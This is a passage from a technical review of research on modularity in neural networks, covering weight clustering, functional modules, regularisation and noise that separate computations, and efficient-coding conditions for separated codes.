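To find out where the clusters come from, Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels, and after pruning they were no more modular than their shuffled copies. With 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten were more modular than every shuffled copy. Gradient descent therefore produces clusters only when the network fits the data. But random labels contain no subtasks, and the networks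 that memorised them were about as modular as those that had learned to recognise digits, so clusters in the weights are weak evidence that a network has divided its task into parts.

Tasks that divide into parts had some effect. Filan and colleagues put two digits side by side and trained networks to give their sum, ignoring the tens. After pruning, 71% of the average group's connection weight went to other groups, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. When both images showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, the figures were 74% and 75%. With images of clothing, the two tasks differed much less. Mixing two unrelated kinds of image in one dataset didn't make the networks more modular. The share of weight going to other groups was between the shares for networks trained on each kind alone. One would expect a lower share if each kind had its own region.

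More modular solutions exist and can be just as accurate. In one experiment, Filan and colleagues randomly assigned the hidden neurons of fully connected networks to ten groups, strengthened the weights within groups and weakened those between them, then trained the networks as usual. Without pruning, the share leaving the average group was 73% instead of 84%, and accuracy on new digits was the same to within 0.1 percentage points. Gradient descent preserved much of this initial structure but had not produced it from an ordinary starting point. The same method had much less effect in convolutional networks.

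### Do the clusters have functions?

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested clusters of this kind by removing each cluster's neurons from one layer at a time. They compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random groups of the same size from the same layer. The clusters were among the most damaging groups to remove more often than chance would predict.

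However, whether the typical cluster mattered more than a random group depended on the network. In a network trained on ImageNet, removing a cluster did roughly 40 to 50% more damage on average than removing a random group. In one trained on small photographs, it did only about half as much damage as removing a random group. A few clusters in that network mattered a great deal, but many mattered little.

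The clusters did not specialise in particular classes of object. If one had handled dogs and another cars, removing either cluster should have hurt some classes much more than others. In the ImageNet network, removing a cluster did more damage overall than removing random neurons, but the damage was spread more evenly over the classes.

Hod and colleagues found better evidence that neurons in a cluster respond to related visual features. They generated an image to excite a whole cluster as strongly as possible, and it usually excited the cluster more than an image generated the same way for a random group of neurons excited that group. The advantage was largest, about twofold, when they grouped neurons by how closely their activity was correlated, partly because neurons that tend to be active together are easier to excite together. When they grouped neurons by their weights, the advantage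 was at most about 20% on average, and some networks showed none. They caution that they can't tell from these tests what a cluster computes.

### Two copies of the same operation

A search that starts from clusters may miss functional modules that don't match them. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from a function and searched for the weights that implement it. They trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights, and trained a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. The mask had to preserve performance on one part of the task while keeping as few weights as possible. The remaining weights are the module for that part.

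In one experiment, networks learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input indicated which to perform. The masks for the two operations overlapped a good deal in the input and output layers and less in between, so the networks had partly separated addition from multiplication. With only its addition weights, a feed-forward network tended to add even when told to multiply. A recurrent network tended to give invalid answers, which suggests its two operations were less separate. Csordás and colleagues doubt that the separation was enough to prevent interference between the operations.

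In another experiment, the networks had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. Both sums use the same operation, so an engineer would build one adder and use it twice. In a recurrent network, deleting the weights for the first sum reduced accuracy on that sum from 100% to 2% but left the second at 100%. Deleting the weights for the second sum reduced its accuracy to 2% and left the first at 99%. This result scores 0.97 on the dissociation index that Saha and colleagues use (the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones), which is almost a perfect double dissociation.

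It did not help to present the sums one after the other, which removed the need to compute them at the same time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sharing an adder is hard to learn because the same weights would have to route numbers to and from it as well as add them. A near-perfect double dissociation can thus reflect wasteful duplication. In these networks, whether two computations shared weights depended mostly on where their inputs and outputs were, and much less on whether the computations were alike.

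In image classifiers, the masks also identified weights that served a single class. Deleting these weights sharply reduced accuracy on that class, whereas Hod and colleagues' clusters showed no preference for particular classes. The two results are compatible because two functions can use the same neurons but different weights between those neurons.

Inputs influence how neurons group even before training. Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2023), in *Functional connectivity modules in recurrent neural networks*, grouped the neurons of recurrent networks by how closely their activity was correlated. They found such groups in untrained networks with random weights, because neurons that happen to receive similar input weights respond alike. They also trained networks to judge which of two noisy stimuli was stronger on average. Cutting one group's connections to the output reduced accuracy to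 almost zero when stimulus 1 was the right answer but did no harm when stimulus 2 was, which means the damaged network nearly always chose stimulus 2. Cutting the other group's connections had the opposite effect. The groups carried evidence for opposite answers to one question, which is a much weaker form of specialisation than separate skills.

### When do two halves specialise?

Béna and Goodman varied these conditions in their networks of two groups of neurons. The groups specialised only weakly unless almost no connections joined them. When each group received its own digit, specialisation depended mainly on the number of connections between the groups. When both groups received both digits, specialisation was much weaker and depended mainly on the number of neurons. The groups divided the work only when they were so small that neither could recognise both digits alone.

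The groups specialised less when the two digits were the same more often, since knowing one digit then provides a good deal of information about the other. Groups that had to recognise different kinds of symbol, such as digits and letters, specialised more. A narrow layer between the groups and the output also increased specialisation, perhaps because it left the output layer less to do.

An ordinary layer usually has more neurons than it needs, and each of them can use all the inputs. If Béna and Goodman's results carry over, training puts little pressure on such a layer to divide its work between groups of neurons. Their networks were tiny, though, and solved only one kind of task.

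### Many tasks in one recurrent network

Recurrent networks trained on many tasks at once are a harder test, because some of the tasks have little in common. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained such networks on a set of tasks from neuroscience. Saha and colleagues repeated this with 11 tasks and 256 neurons. They concentrated on pointing in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger, two tasks that share no computation.

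For each neuron, they compared how much its activity varied during the two tasks:

(variance in task A − variance in task B) / (variance in task A + variance in task B)

A neuron's value is 1 if its activity varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. Saha and colleagues called a neuron specialised if its value was above 0.5 or below −0.5.

The result depended on the activation function, which each neuron applies to its summed input. With softplus, whose output is always positive and close to zero for strongly negative inputs, 74% of neurons were specialised, compared with only 30% with tanh, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues had seen the same contrast and concluded that tanh networks lack modular structure. In 2024, Laura Driscoll and colleagues described such networks as reusing patterns of activity across tasks (shared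 dynamical motifs). They suggested that the networks' structure might not correspond to single neurons.

Saha and colleagues tested this by searching for separable directions of joint activity and then removing them while the network performed the tasks. The table gives the dissociation index for the three levels of modularity.

| What the search could do | Softplus | tanh |
|---|---:|---:|
| Assign whole neurons to tasks | 0.59 | 0.00 |
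| Rotate the space of activity | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Apply any linear map within a bound on stretching | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks kept the two tasks apart, but not in separate neurons. A more thorough search for the best assignment of neurons only raised their score from 0.00 to 0.08. Ordinary training on a mixture of tasks can therefore produce functional modules, and the choice of activation function affects whether those modules occupy separate neurons. The search over linear maps is imperfect, since for softplus it scored worse than the search over rotations, even though every rotation is a linear map.

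Networks did not separate tasks that overlap. Saha and colleagues paired a comparison of two stimuli with a version that has a delay between them, and with a version that has a distracting input to ignore. The best score for either pair was about 0.05 in softplus networks and almost 0 in tanh networks, as one would expect if the network uses the same machinery for both tasks in a pair. These tasks also share inputs and outputs, unlike the two sums that Csordás and colleagues' networks computed separately.

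In a further experiment, ten tanh networks received moving coloured stimuli and a cue to report either the motion or the colour. A linear map separated the two judgements, but assigning neurons or rotating the space did not. Removing the motion directions reduced accuracy on motion from 87% to 51% and on colour only from 87% to 84%. Removing the colour directions reduced accuracy on colour to 56% and on motion to 85%. The index was about 0.28, but it could hardly have exceeded 0.37, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. Removing everything outside these directions reduced accuracy on both judgements to about 72%, so the networks also relied on activity that the two judgements shared.

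Saha and colleagues ran two controls to check whether the search had created this separation. Random maps that stretched the space exactly as much as the successful ones scored about 0.001. When they shuffled the correct answers before the search, the search reached a score of only 0.01. Together with the failure to separate overlapping tasks, these controls are good evidence that the separation was already in the networks.

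### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate directions in networks that other researchers had trained on images and text. For vision, they rendered photographs in many artistic styles and searched for one set of directions for content and another for style. They then looked up each test image's 99 nearest neighbours in each set. With a linear map, in one vision transformer, the style neighbours included 16 times as many images in the same style as the content neighbours. The content neighbours included about five times as many images of the same scene as the style neighbours. With a rotation, the ratios were about 7 and 2.6. When the search could only sort neurons into two sets, both ratios were close to 1, meaning no separation. Most other architectures showed the same pattern, but in the ResNet family even a linear map hardly separated content from style.

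For language, the aim was to separate syntax from meaning. The directions for meaning had to match a sentence with its paraphrase, and those for syntax had to match it with sentences that have the same grammatical form but different words. A score of 0 means that both sets of directions find the right matches equally often, and 1 means that only the intended set does. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, sorting neurons gave 0 for both syntax and meaning. A rotation gave 0.85 for syntax and 0.48 for meaning, and a linear map gave 0.95 and 0.79. In two smaller models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, rotations and linear maps also separated syntax from meaning much better than sorting neurons did. The scores for meaning may be somewhat too high, because paraphrases often share words.

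Controls again suggest that the method doesn't create the separation itself. With shuffled content and style labels, the vision transformer's scores stayed near chance. The method also failed to separate an image's content from the digit it depicts, as expected, because the content determines the digit. However, some of the linear maps for vision stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others. At that ratio, two directions can be almost identical and still count as separate. Saha and colleagues also found separation with maps that stretched directions much less unevenly, but the rotations are safer evidence because they involve no stretching.

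The larger weakness is that these tests check whether information can be retrieved, not whether removing it damages behaviour. They show that information about syntax and meaning is available in different directions, but not that the model uses those directions separately. In each of the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion. Its predictions were good, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. To establish functional modules in the language models, someone would have to remove the syntax directions and check that the model gets worse at handling grammar but not meaning, then remove the meaning directions and check for the opposite result.

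## Which penalties and kinds of noise keep computations apart?

Developers often add noise or a penalty on large weights when training a network, to keep it from fitting accidental details of its training data. Some of these additions also affect whether unrelated computations end up in separate neurons. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) compared several of them on a task with four independent parts, in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. The comparison builds on an earlier evolutionary experiment by Fiete and other colleagues.

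### Noise in evolving logic networks

McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023), in *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, evolved Boolean networks. Every node is on or off, and a table determines its next state from the current states of a few other nodes. Each network received its inputs at the start, ran for several steps and had to produce the right answer at an output node. At each step, noise flipped each node with a probability of about 1%.

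When the task was a single AND or XOR, over 80% of the evolved networks gave wrong answers less often than noise flipped an individual node. Most used an error-correcting code. The network settled into one of two patterns that differed in nearly every node, so a few flips couldn't turn one answer into the other.

McCourt and colleagues then evolved networks to compute two unrelated ANDs at once. With noise, the networks evolved into two unconnected parts, one for each AND, while without noise they looked like random graphs. When the two ANDs shared an input, the networks mostly formed two modules, connected only to pass on that input.

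McCourt and colleagues suggest that errors spread along connections, so a network that must be reliable does better without connections it doesn't need. Noise would then work much like a connection cost. They report results from all 150 populations for the single functions but illustrate modularity with example networks, so it is less clear how reliably modules evolve.

### Four functions in one network

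Qian and colleagues tested whether noise has the same effect under gradient descent. Their network had four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each output had to be a different, randomly generated nonlinear function of one input, and the inputs varied independently between −2 and 2. The neurons used a leaky ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive sums unchanged and divides negative ones by ten.

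Four separate paths would solve this task, but there are far more solutions in which the early layers mix the inputs and the later layers unmix them.

During training, Qian and colleagues added noise with a variance of σ²|h|^α to every hidden neuron's activity h. With α = 0, the noise is additive, so it is equally large for all neurons. With α = 1, the variance grows in proportion to activity, as in a Poisson process, which roughly describes the firing of some real neurons. With α = 2, the noise is multiplicative, so its standard deviation grows in proportion to activity. They set σ to 0.1, so a neuron with an activity of 4 received noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on α.

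To count the groups of neurons in a layer, they compared the neurons' incoming weights. They took the absolute values of each neuron's weights and scaled them so that their squares added up to 1. To measure how similar two neurons were, they multiplied the two weights from each input and added up the products. The result is 1 if the neurons draw on the inputs in the same proportions and 0 if they share no inputs.

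Now imagine a walker who moves at random between the neurons of a layer, choosing each destination with a probability proportional to its similarity to the current neuron. If S is the matrix of similarities and D the diagonal matrix of its row sums, D⁻¹S contains the walker's probabilities. The graph Laplacian is

L = I − D⁻¹S,

where I is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of L, the factors by which it stretches certain directions without turning them, reveal the groups, because each group that the walker can't leave contributes one eigenvalue of 0.

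Suppose two of four neurons read only input a and the other two read only input b. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 1 and 1. If all four neurons read both inputs equally, the eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The groups in a trained network are rarely perfectly separate, so Qian and colleagues sorted the eigenvalues and looked for the largest jump. If there are four groups, the largest jump is between the fourth and fifth eigenvalues.

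The jump appeared with Poisson and multiplicative noise, but not with additive noise or no noise. But multiplicative noise did not produce groups in a linear network (one with no activation function) that had to copy its four inputs to its outputs.

### Why additive noise doesn't separate the functions

If a neuron has noise of variance σ² and an outgoing weight w, the connection adds an average squared error of σ²w² to the next layer. These errors sum to σ² times the sum of the squared weights over all connections. Additive noise therefore acts like an L2 penalty, a penalty on squared weights closely related to weight decay.

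An L2 penalty is the same for a separated layer and a rotated one. In the earlier example of mixed selectivity, two neurons carried (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2, a 45-degree rotation of the quantities a and b. Their four incoming weights all have an absolute value of about 0.71, so the squares are ½ each and add up to 2. If each neuron carried one quantity instead, the weights would be 1, 0, 0 and 1, and their squares would also add up to 2. An L1 penalty is lower for the separated layer, at 2 compared with 2.83 for the rotated one.

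In a linear network, rotating a layer leaves the L2 penalty unchanged and the next layer can undo the rotation, so the penalty never favours separate neurons. This argument is weaker for nonlinear networks. Their activation function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating a layer usually changes what the network computes and may affect how well it performs the task, even though the penalty stays the same. Qian and colleagues expected L2 to fail to separate computations in nonlinear networks too, and their results confirmed this on the task they tested.

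The effect of additive noise is also easy to reduce. With a leaky ReLU, a network can multiply a hidden layer's activity by 10 and divide the outgoing weights by 10 without changing its output. This cuts the squared error from additive noise by a factor of 100 and from Poisson noise by a factor of 10, but doesn't change the error from multiplicative noise.

### Why noise that grows with activity can separate them

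When noise depends on activity, a connection of weight w from a neuron with activity h adds an average squared error of σ²w²|h|^α. Qian and colleagues removed the noise and used the corresponding sum as a penalty:

L_WA = Σ w²|h|^α

The weighted-activity penalty is a sum over all connections between layers. With α = 2, each term is (wh)², the square of the signal that the connection carries. The penalty only approximates the effect of noise in a deep network, because it leaves out what happens to each error after the next layer. Networks trained with this penalty and no noise still formed four groups, whether α was 1 or 2.

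In a linear network, the penalty with α = 2 is the same for both layers in the example above. If each neuron carries one quantity, the squared signals to the outputs add up to a² + b². In the rotated layer, each output receives half of h₁² + h₂², which is (a² + b²)/2, so the total is also a² + b². The output for a picks up noise that depends on b in the rotated layer, but less noise that depends on a, because the noise in the two neurons partly averages out.

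Dropout leads to the same penalty in linear networks. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, derived it exactly for one hidden layer and independent inputs of equal variance:

λ Σ ‖incoming weights‖² ‖outgoing weights‖²

The sum runs over the hidden neurons, the bars denote the length of a list of weights, and λ grows with the share of neurons silenced. Mianjy and colleagues proved that the product of the two lengths is the same for every hidden neuron in the best solutions. This equality can favour mixing. Suppose a network with two hidden neurons has to output 3a and b. With one neuron for each quantity, the products are 3 and 1, and the sum of their squares is 10. If the network mixes the quantities, it can make both products 2, which lowers the sum to 8. With four hidden neurons, it could reach the minimum of 4 without mixing, using three neurons for a and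 one for b.

Qian and colleagues have no exact formula for nonlinear networks, but there is a plausible reason why these networks behave differently. A neuron with a leaky ReLU changes slope when its input crosses zero. If its input mixes a and b, the change happens along a line that depends on both, although the desired output depends only on a. Other neurons then have to cancel the unwanted dependence on b.

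Without noise, two signals that cancel each other don't reduce accuracy. With multiplicative noise of strength 0.1, signals of 5 and −5 each have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so together they add a variance of 0.5 to an output they would otherwise not affect. Separate paths avoid this added variance because they don't need cancelling signals.

The data matter as well as the activation function. If only one input is non-zero at a time, Poisson noise in a linear network acts as a penalty on each hidden neuron's squared outgoing weights multiplied by its absolute incoming weights. In the two-neuron example, this penalty is 2 for the separated layer and 2.83 for the rotated one, so it favors separation. Qian and colleagues did find separate groups when they trained a linear network on such inputs with Poisson noise.

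### How the alternatives compare

| Noise or penalty during training | Result on the four functions |
|---|---|
| None, or additive noise | No separate groups |
| Poisson or multiplicative noise | Four groups |
| Weighted-activity penalty | Four groups |
| The same penalty, with tanh or sigmoid neurons | Weaker separation |
| Penalty on squared activity | Separate groups, but some neurons stay inactive |
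| L2 penalty on weights | No separate groups |
| L1 penalty on weights | Very sparse weights, unstable eigenvalues |
| Dropout of 5% of neurons | Separate groups |

A plain penalty on activity can shut a neuron down permanently. The weighted version avoids this because a neuron with almost no outgoing weight is penalized very little, so it can stay active and become useful later.

The result for L1 depends partly on the measure. L1 leaves many neurons with incoming weights close to zero. The measure scales every neuron's weights to the same total, so the meaningless leftover weights of an unused neuron count as much as the weights of a working one.

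The L1 penalty also favours using few neurons. Passing a value through a single neuron takes two weights of 1, for a penalty of 2, while splitting it evenly over four neurons takes eight weights of ½, for a penalty of 4. A network that copied each of four inputs through its own neuron would be fully separated, even though most of its hidden neurons did nothing. Qian and colleagues describe the connections they got with L1 on the copying task as sparse but not modular. Removing the unused neurons before looking for groups would be a fairer test.

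The comparison between ReLU and tanh has a similar problem. Qian and colleagues expected the penalty to be weaker for tanh and sigmoid because these functions level off for large inputs. Tanh is also almost linear for small inputs. But their eigenvalue measure detects separation only when computations use separate neurons. It would miss the separation in the tanh networks that Saha and colleagues studied, which kept two tasks apart in different directions of shared activity.

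Dropout fits the theory fairly well. If a neuron with activity h is set to zero with probability p, the noise is −h with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average square is ph². Dropout of 5% is therefore about as strong as multiplicative noise with σ = 0.22. The equivalence is looser in deep ReLU networks. According to *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016), dropout's implied penalty in these networks can be negative and depends on the correct answers as well as the inputs.

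Qian and colleagues also tested the weighted-activity penalty on tasks that require some mixing between functions. The penalty confined the mixing to the one layer where it was necessary. When the network had to combine the second and third inputs before applying the four functions, its first layer had three groups and its later layers had four. When it had to combine two of the functions' outputs, the four groups stayed separate until the last layer.

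### Evidence from image classifiers

No other group appears to have replicated these results or tested the weighted-activity penalty on a large network. The closest independent evidence comes from small image classifiers and only partly supports the results.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, analysed 249 networks that had learned to recognise handwritten digits. They grouped the 64 neurons in each hidden layer by similarity of function, and calculated Q from these similarities instead of from connections. Like Qian and colleagues, they had expected L2 to make little difference because it is unaffected by rotation, but it raised Q. They had expected L1 to raise Q by making the weights sparse, but its effect was surprisingly weak. They note that the two penalties made the weights about equally sparse, which may explain why their effects were similar.

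Filan and colleagues also found that L1 and L2 penalties had inconsistent effects on clustering in the weights, sometimes producing networks with misleadingly clear clusters and sometimes networks with remarkably few. A penalty aimed directly at clustering was more dependable. It made fully connected networks more clustered with little loss of performance, though it failed in convolutional networks.

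Dropout had the largest effect on Q in Lange and colleagues' networks. It raised Q, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading functions over many neurons. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* also reports that dropout had a strong effect on how clustered the weights were. On three image datasets, networks trained with dropout hardly overlapped on this measure with those trained without it.

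However, Lange and colleagues don't think dropout separated the network's computations. The number of clusters barely changed, but neurons within a cluster became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could replace another that dropout had silenced. Mianjy and colleagues' result is consistent with this. They found that dropout in a linear network favours many neurons of limited influence over a few important ones.

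Copying and separation can occur together. In Qian and colleagues' task, several neurons in a group can do similar work while different groups handle different inputs. The task has a known division into four functions, so researchers can check the groups against it. Digit recognition has no known division, so a higher Q there may reflect only copying.

Another difficulty is that neurons that respond to similar input features don't necessarily affect the output in similar ways. Lange and colleagues found little agreement between clusters based on inputs and clusters based on effects on the output. Qian and colleagues grouped neurons by their incoming weights. The two groupings should coincide in their main task, where each input belongs to one output, but they need not coincide in most tasks.

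### The cost in accuracy and data

Stronger noise separates the functions more clearly but makes the network learn them less accurately. Qian and colleagues found this trade-off in a small network with multiplicative noise, even when they switched the noise off for testing. They chose σ = 0.1 for their main experiments because it roughly balanced the two effects. The weighted-activity penalty avoids disrupting training with random noise.

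Separate groups still need enough data to appear. The number of examples required grew exponentially as Qian and colleagues increased the number of independent functions, D.

Their explanation is that the network has to find out from the data that each output ignores all but one input. To do so, it must estimate how the output changes when each input changes, using examples close enough together that the function is almost a straight line between them. Suppose that these examples must lie within a cube of side s, while each input varies over a range of length r. The cube contains a share (s/r)^D of the examples, and the network needs somewhat more than D of them in it. The total number required is about

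N ≈ βD(r/s)^D,

where β is greater than 1. If r/s is 4 and β is 2, two functions take 64 examples, four take about 2,000 and eight take about a million. A learner that knew the structure in advance could treat the functions as separate problems, and the number of examples would not have to grow with D at all.

This estimate is for a learner that could represent any function and assumes nothing about the task. Tasks with more regularities might need fewer examples. But with a penalty that only favours separate solutions, the network still has to learn from the data which inputs are irrelevant.

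### Robustness and generalisation

Once networks trained with the weighted-activity penalty had enough data to become modular, they coped better with noise than networks trained with L2. Qian and colleagues added multiplicative noise only during testing. They attribute the advantage to separate paths, because a mixed network relies on irrelevant signals cancelling exactly, which noise would disrupt. However, the penalty is an estimate of the error that such noise causes, so it should make a network more robust even if no modules form. Modularity and robustness improved at about the same amount of data, which fits their explanation but doesn't rule out the simpler one.

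The gains in generalisation come from networks whose modules Qian and colleagues built in by hand. The task was to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs,

f(x₁, x₂) = exp[−2(x₁² + x₂²)].

The training examples covered only the half of a circle where both inputs had the same sign, and the test covered the other half. A network that processed each input in a separate module before combining the results usually did almost as well on the test half as on the training half, while a fully connected network did much worse. Each module had learned the square of its input, up to scaling and a constant, and these squares also give the right answer for new combinations of signs.

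Even with separate modules, two or three of 20 runs learned a different function that fit the training half of the data but was wrong on the other half. The modular network also did much better than the fully connected one when the functions were random combinations of sine waves and the training data covered scattered patches. All these networks were trained with weight decay alone. The experiments therefore support building in modules that match the task, but they don't test whether modules that emerge from noise or the weighted-activity penalty generalise as well.

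## For which data is a separated code the cheapest?

The inputs in Qian and colleagues' task varied independently, but most variables in the world are related. For example, an animal that knows where it is can often guess how far it is from food. Whether such variables should still get separate neurons depends on the data. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) identifies exactly which data give a separated code the lowest total penalty in a simple network. The network's neurons can't have negative activity, and both activity and weights are penalized. The penalty stands for the energy that neurons use, though noise can be another reason to penalize activity.

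### Why mixing takes a higher baseline

The theory builds on *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022). A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so to represent a variable that goes above and below zero, it needs a baseline rate (a bias) that keeps its activity from going negative.

Suppose e₁ and e₂ vary independently between −a and a, with equal variance. A neuron that carries only e₁ needs a bias of a. A neuron that carries 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ has the same variance, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. But it falls as low as −1.4a when e₁ is at its minimum and e₂ is at its maximum, so it needs a bias of 1.4a. For a zero-mean variable, the average squared activity is the variance plus the squared bias. The mixed neuron therefore uses more energy to carry the same amount of variation.

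Whittington and colleagues proved that, with independent variables of this kind, each neuron in the cheapest linear code encodes at most one variable. The argument requires only that the extremes of the two variables sometimes occur together, not that the variables are fully independent.

### Two small data sets

Two data sets with four equally common points each show the difference. A network has to encode the variables s₁ and s₂ in two neurons, and can use either of these codes:

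- mixed: s₁ + s₂ + b and s₁ − s₂ + b
- separated: √2·s₁ + b and √2·s₂ + b

In both codes, the squared incoming weights add up to 4 and the squared weights needed to recover s₁ and s₂ add up to 1, so only the activity penalty can differ.

In the first data set, the points are the corners of a square, (±1, ±1). The sum s₁ + s₂ is 2, 0, 0 or −2, so the first mixed neuron needs a bias of 2. Its activity is 4, 2, 2 or 0, with an average square of 6. The second mixed neuron has the same average square, for a total of 12. A separated neuron needs a bias of only √2. Its activity is 2√2 half the time and 0 otherwise, with an average square of 4, so the total for the two separated neurons is 8.

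In the second data set, the points are (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), so s₁ + s₂ is always 1 or −1. The mixed neurons need a bias of only 1, and each has an activity of 2 or 0, for a total cost of 4. The separated neurons still need a bias of √2, because each variable still reaches −1. Their activities are 2√2, √2, √2 and 0, for a total cost of 6, so mixing is now cheaper.

The variables in the second data set are statistically dependent, since one is always zero when the other isn't. But dependence alone doesn't lower the cost of mixing. Suppose that (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the first data set each occur 40% of the time and the other two corners 10% each. The variables then have a correlation of 0.6, yet the codes still cost 8 and 12. One mixed neuron varies more than before and the other varies less by the same amount, while both keep the bias of 2. The biases stay the same as long as all four corners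 occur.

### The exact condition

Dorrell and colleagues studied a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes its input in a layer of neurons and reconstructs the input from their activity. Its activity z and the variables s must satisfy

z = W_in s + b_in,  s = W_out z + b_out,  z ≥ 0.

Among all the codes that do so, the theory looks for the one that minimises

⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²),

where the angle brackets denote the average over the data and λ sets the price of weights relative to activity.

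Let s̄ be the variables after subtracting their means, with signs chosen so that no variable's minimum is further from zero than its maximum. Theorem 2.1 is that the cheapest code is separated if and only if

(min w·s̄)² + Σ wⱼwₖ⟨s̄ⱼs̄ₖ⟩ > Σ (wⱼ min s̄ⱼ)²

for every list of weights w with at least two non-zero entries. The minima are over the data points, and the first sum runs over all pairs with j ≠ k.

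The first term is the squared bias of a neuron that mixes the variables with weights w. The second is the change in that neuron's variance due to correlations between the variables. The right-hand side is the sum of the squared biases of the neurons that would encode the variables separately. For w = (1, 1), the inequality holds for the corners of the square (4 > 2) but fails for the second data set (1 > 2). If it fails for even one choice of weights, the optimal code mixes at least some of the variables.

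The weight-penalty coefficient, λ, does not appear in the condition. Removing the corner (−1, −1) from the square shows why. With the three remaining points equally common, the fully mixed code has an activity penalty of 8. The separated code has a penalty of about 5.33 if its neurons carry √2(1 − s₁) and √2(1 − s₂). But s₁ + s₂ is now 2 at one point and 0 at the other two, so a neuron can carry this sum without a bias.

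Suppose that a third neuron carries √0.2·(s₁ + s₂) and the other two shrink from √2 to √1.8 to compensate. The activity cost falls to about 5.07, while the sum of the squared weights rises only from 5 to 5.01. Halving the third neuron's squared weights would halve the saving in activity but cut the extra weight cost to about a quarter. Adding a weak enough mixed neuron therefore lowers the total cost however strongly weights are penalized, so the separated code no longer has the lowest cost, as it did before the one point was removed.

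### The same condition as a picture

The condition also has a geometric form. The convex hull of the data is the smallest convex shape that contains every point; in two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. Let F be the matrix with the squared minima, (min s̄ⱼ)², on its diagonal and the negative covariances, −⟨s̄ⱼs̄ₖ⟩, everywhere else. The points y with

yᵀF⁻¹y = 1

usually form an ellipse. The cheapest code is separated if and only if the convex hull encloses this ellipse.

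In both data sets of four equally common points, F is the identity matrix, so the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The first data set's hull is the square with corners (±1, ±1), which encloses the circle, so the cheapest code is separated. The second data set's hull is a diamond that lies inside the circle, so the cheapest code is mixed. The square touches the circle where the axes cross it, which is the only place the hull and the ellipse may meet, according to *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026).

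The ellipse shows why Dorrell and colleagues emphasise the range of joint values. Points at the corners of the data push the hull outward, while points in the middle don't change it, although they can change the ellipse by shifting the means and covariances. If every pair of variables reaches all four combinations of its extremes, a separated code is always optimal. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a hull with slightly cut corners can still enclose the ellipse.

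### Cutting corners in trained networks

Dorrell and colleagues first checked the condition on linear autoencoders. In one test, removing a single point from a data set left part of the ellipse outside the hull and changed the optimal code from separated to mixed. Across many other data sets, the condition correctly predicted which codes would be separated, whereas a standard measure of statistical dependence did not.

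They then trained nonlinear networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. One task was a variant of the "what" and "where" problem that Rueckl and Bullinaria used. Each image had 81 pixels, divided into nine regions of nine, and only one pixel was on. The network had to report which region the lit pixel was in and its position within that region. It had 25 hidden ReLU neurons, which output zero when their summed input is negative, and training penalised squared weights and squared activity.

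When the data included all 81 combinations, separate neurons represented "what" and "where". Without the constraints, the neurons mixed the two. Bullinaria had found that squared error can favour modules, but these networks also learned from squared error, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Removing a single combination from one corner did not mix the code, but removing more did. Removing combinations along the diagonals, including one from each corner, left the neurons separated. Dorrell and colleagues also correlated the two variables by repeating some combinations, which keeps the full range. This caused less mixing than removing combinations from a corner when the statistical dependence was equally strong. They found the same pattern in a nonlinear autoencoder with three variables and in a model trained on images with six variables.

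Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to produce two waves of different frequencies. The networks mixed the waves when one frequency was a whole multiple of the other, and otherwise separated them. For example, cos t and cos 2t never reach their minima together, because cos 2t is 1 when cos t is −1. A neuron that carries cos t + 0.1 cos 2t therefore needs a bias of only 0.9, while a neuron that carries cos t alone needs a bias of 1. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, so mixing them does not reduce the bias a neuron needs.

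### Space and reward in entorhinal cortex

The theory also offers an explanation for two recordings that seem to conflict. Grid cells, found in a brain area called the entorhinal cortex, fire when an animal is at any of the locations that form a regular lattice. In 2019 Charlotte Boccara and colleagues found that these lattices warped towards rewarded places, so the cells carried information about both space and reward. In the same year William Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the lattices, but the cells still represented only space.

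Whittington and colleagues proposed that the cells mix space and reward when the two are not independent. But they were not independent in Butler's experiment either, since some places were much more likely to hold a reward than others. Dorrell and colleagues instead attribute the mixing to the range of combinations of position and reward that occurred. Boccara's team kept the possible reward locations fixed for a whole day, so many combinations never occurred. Butler's team alternated sessions with a specific reward location and sessions with randomly scattered rewards, so every combination was possible.

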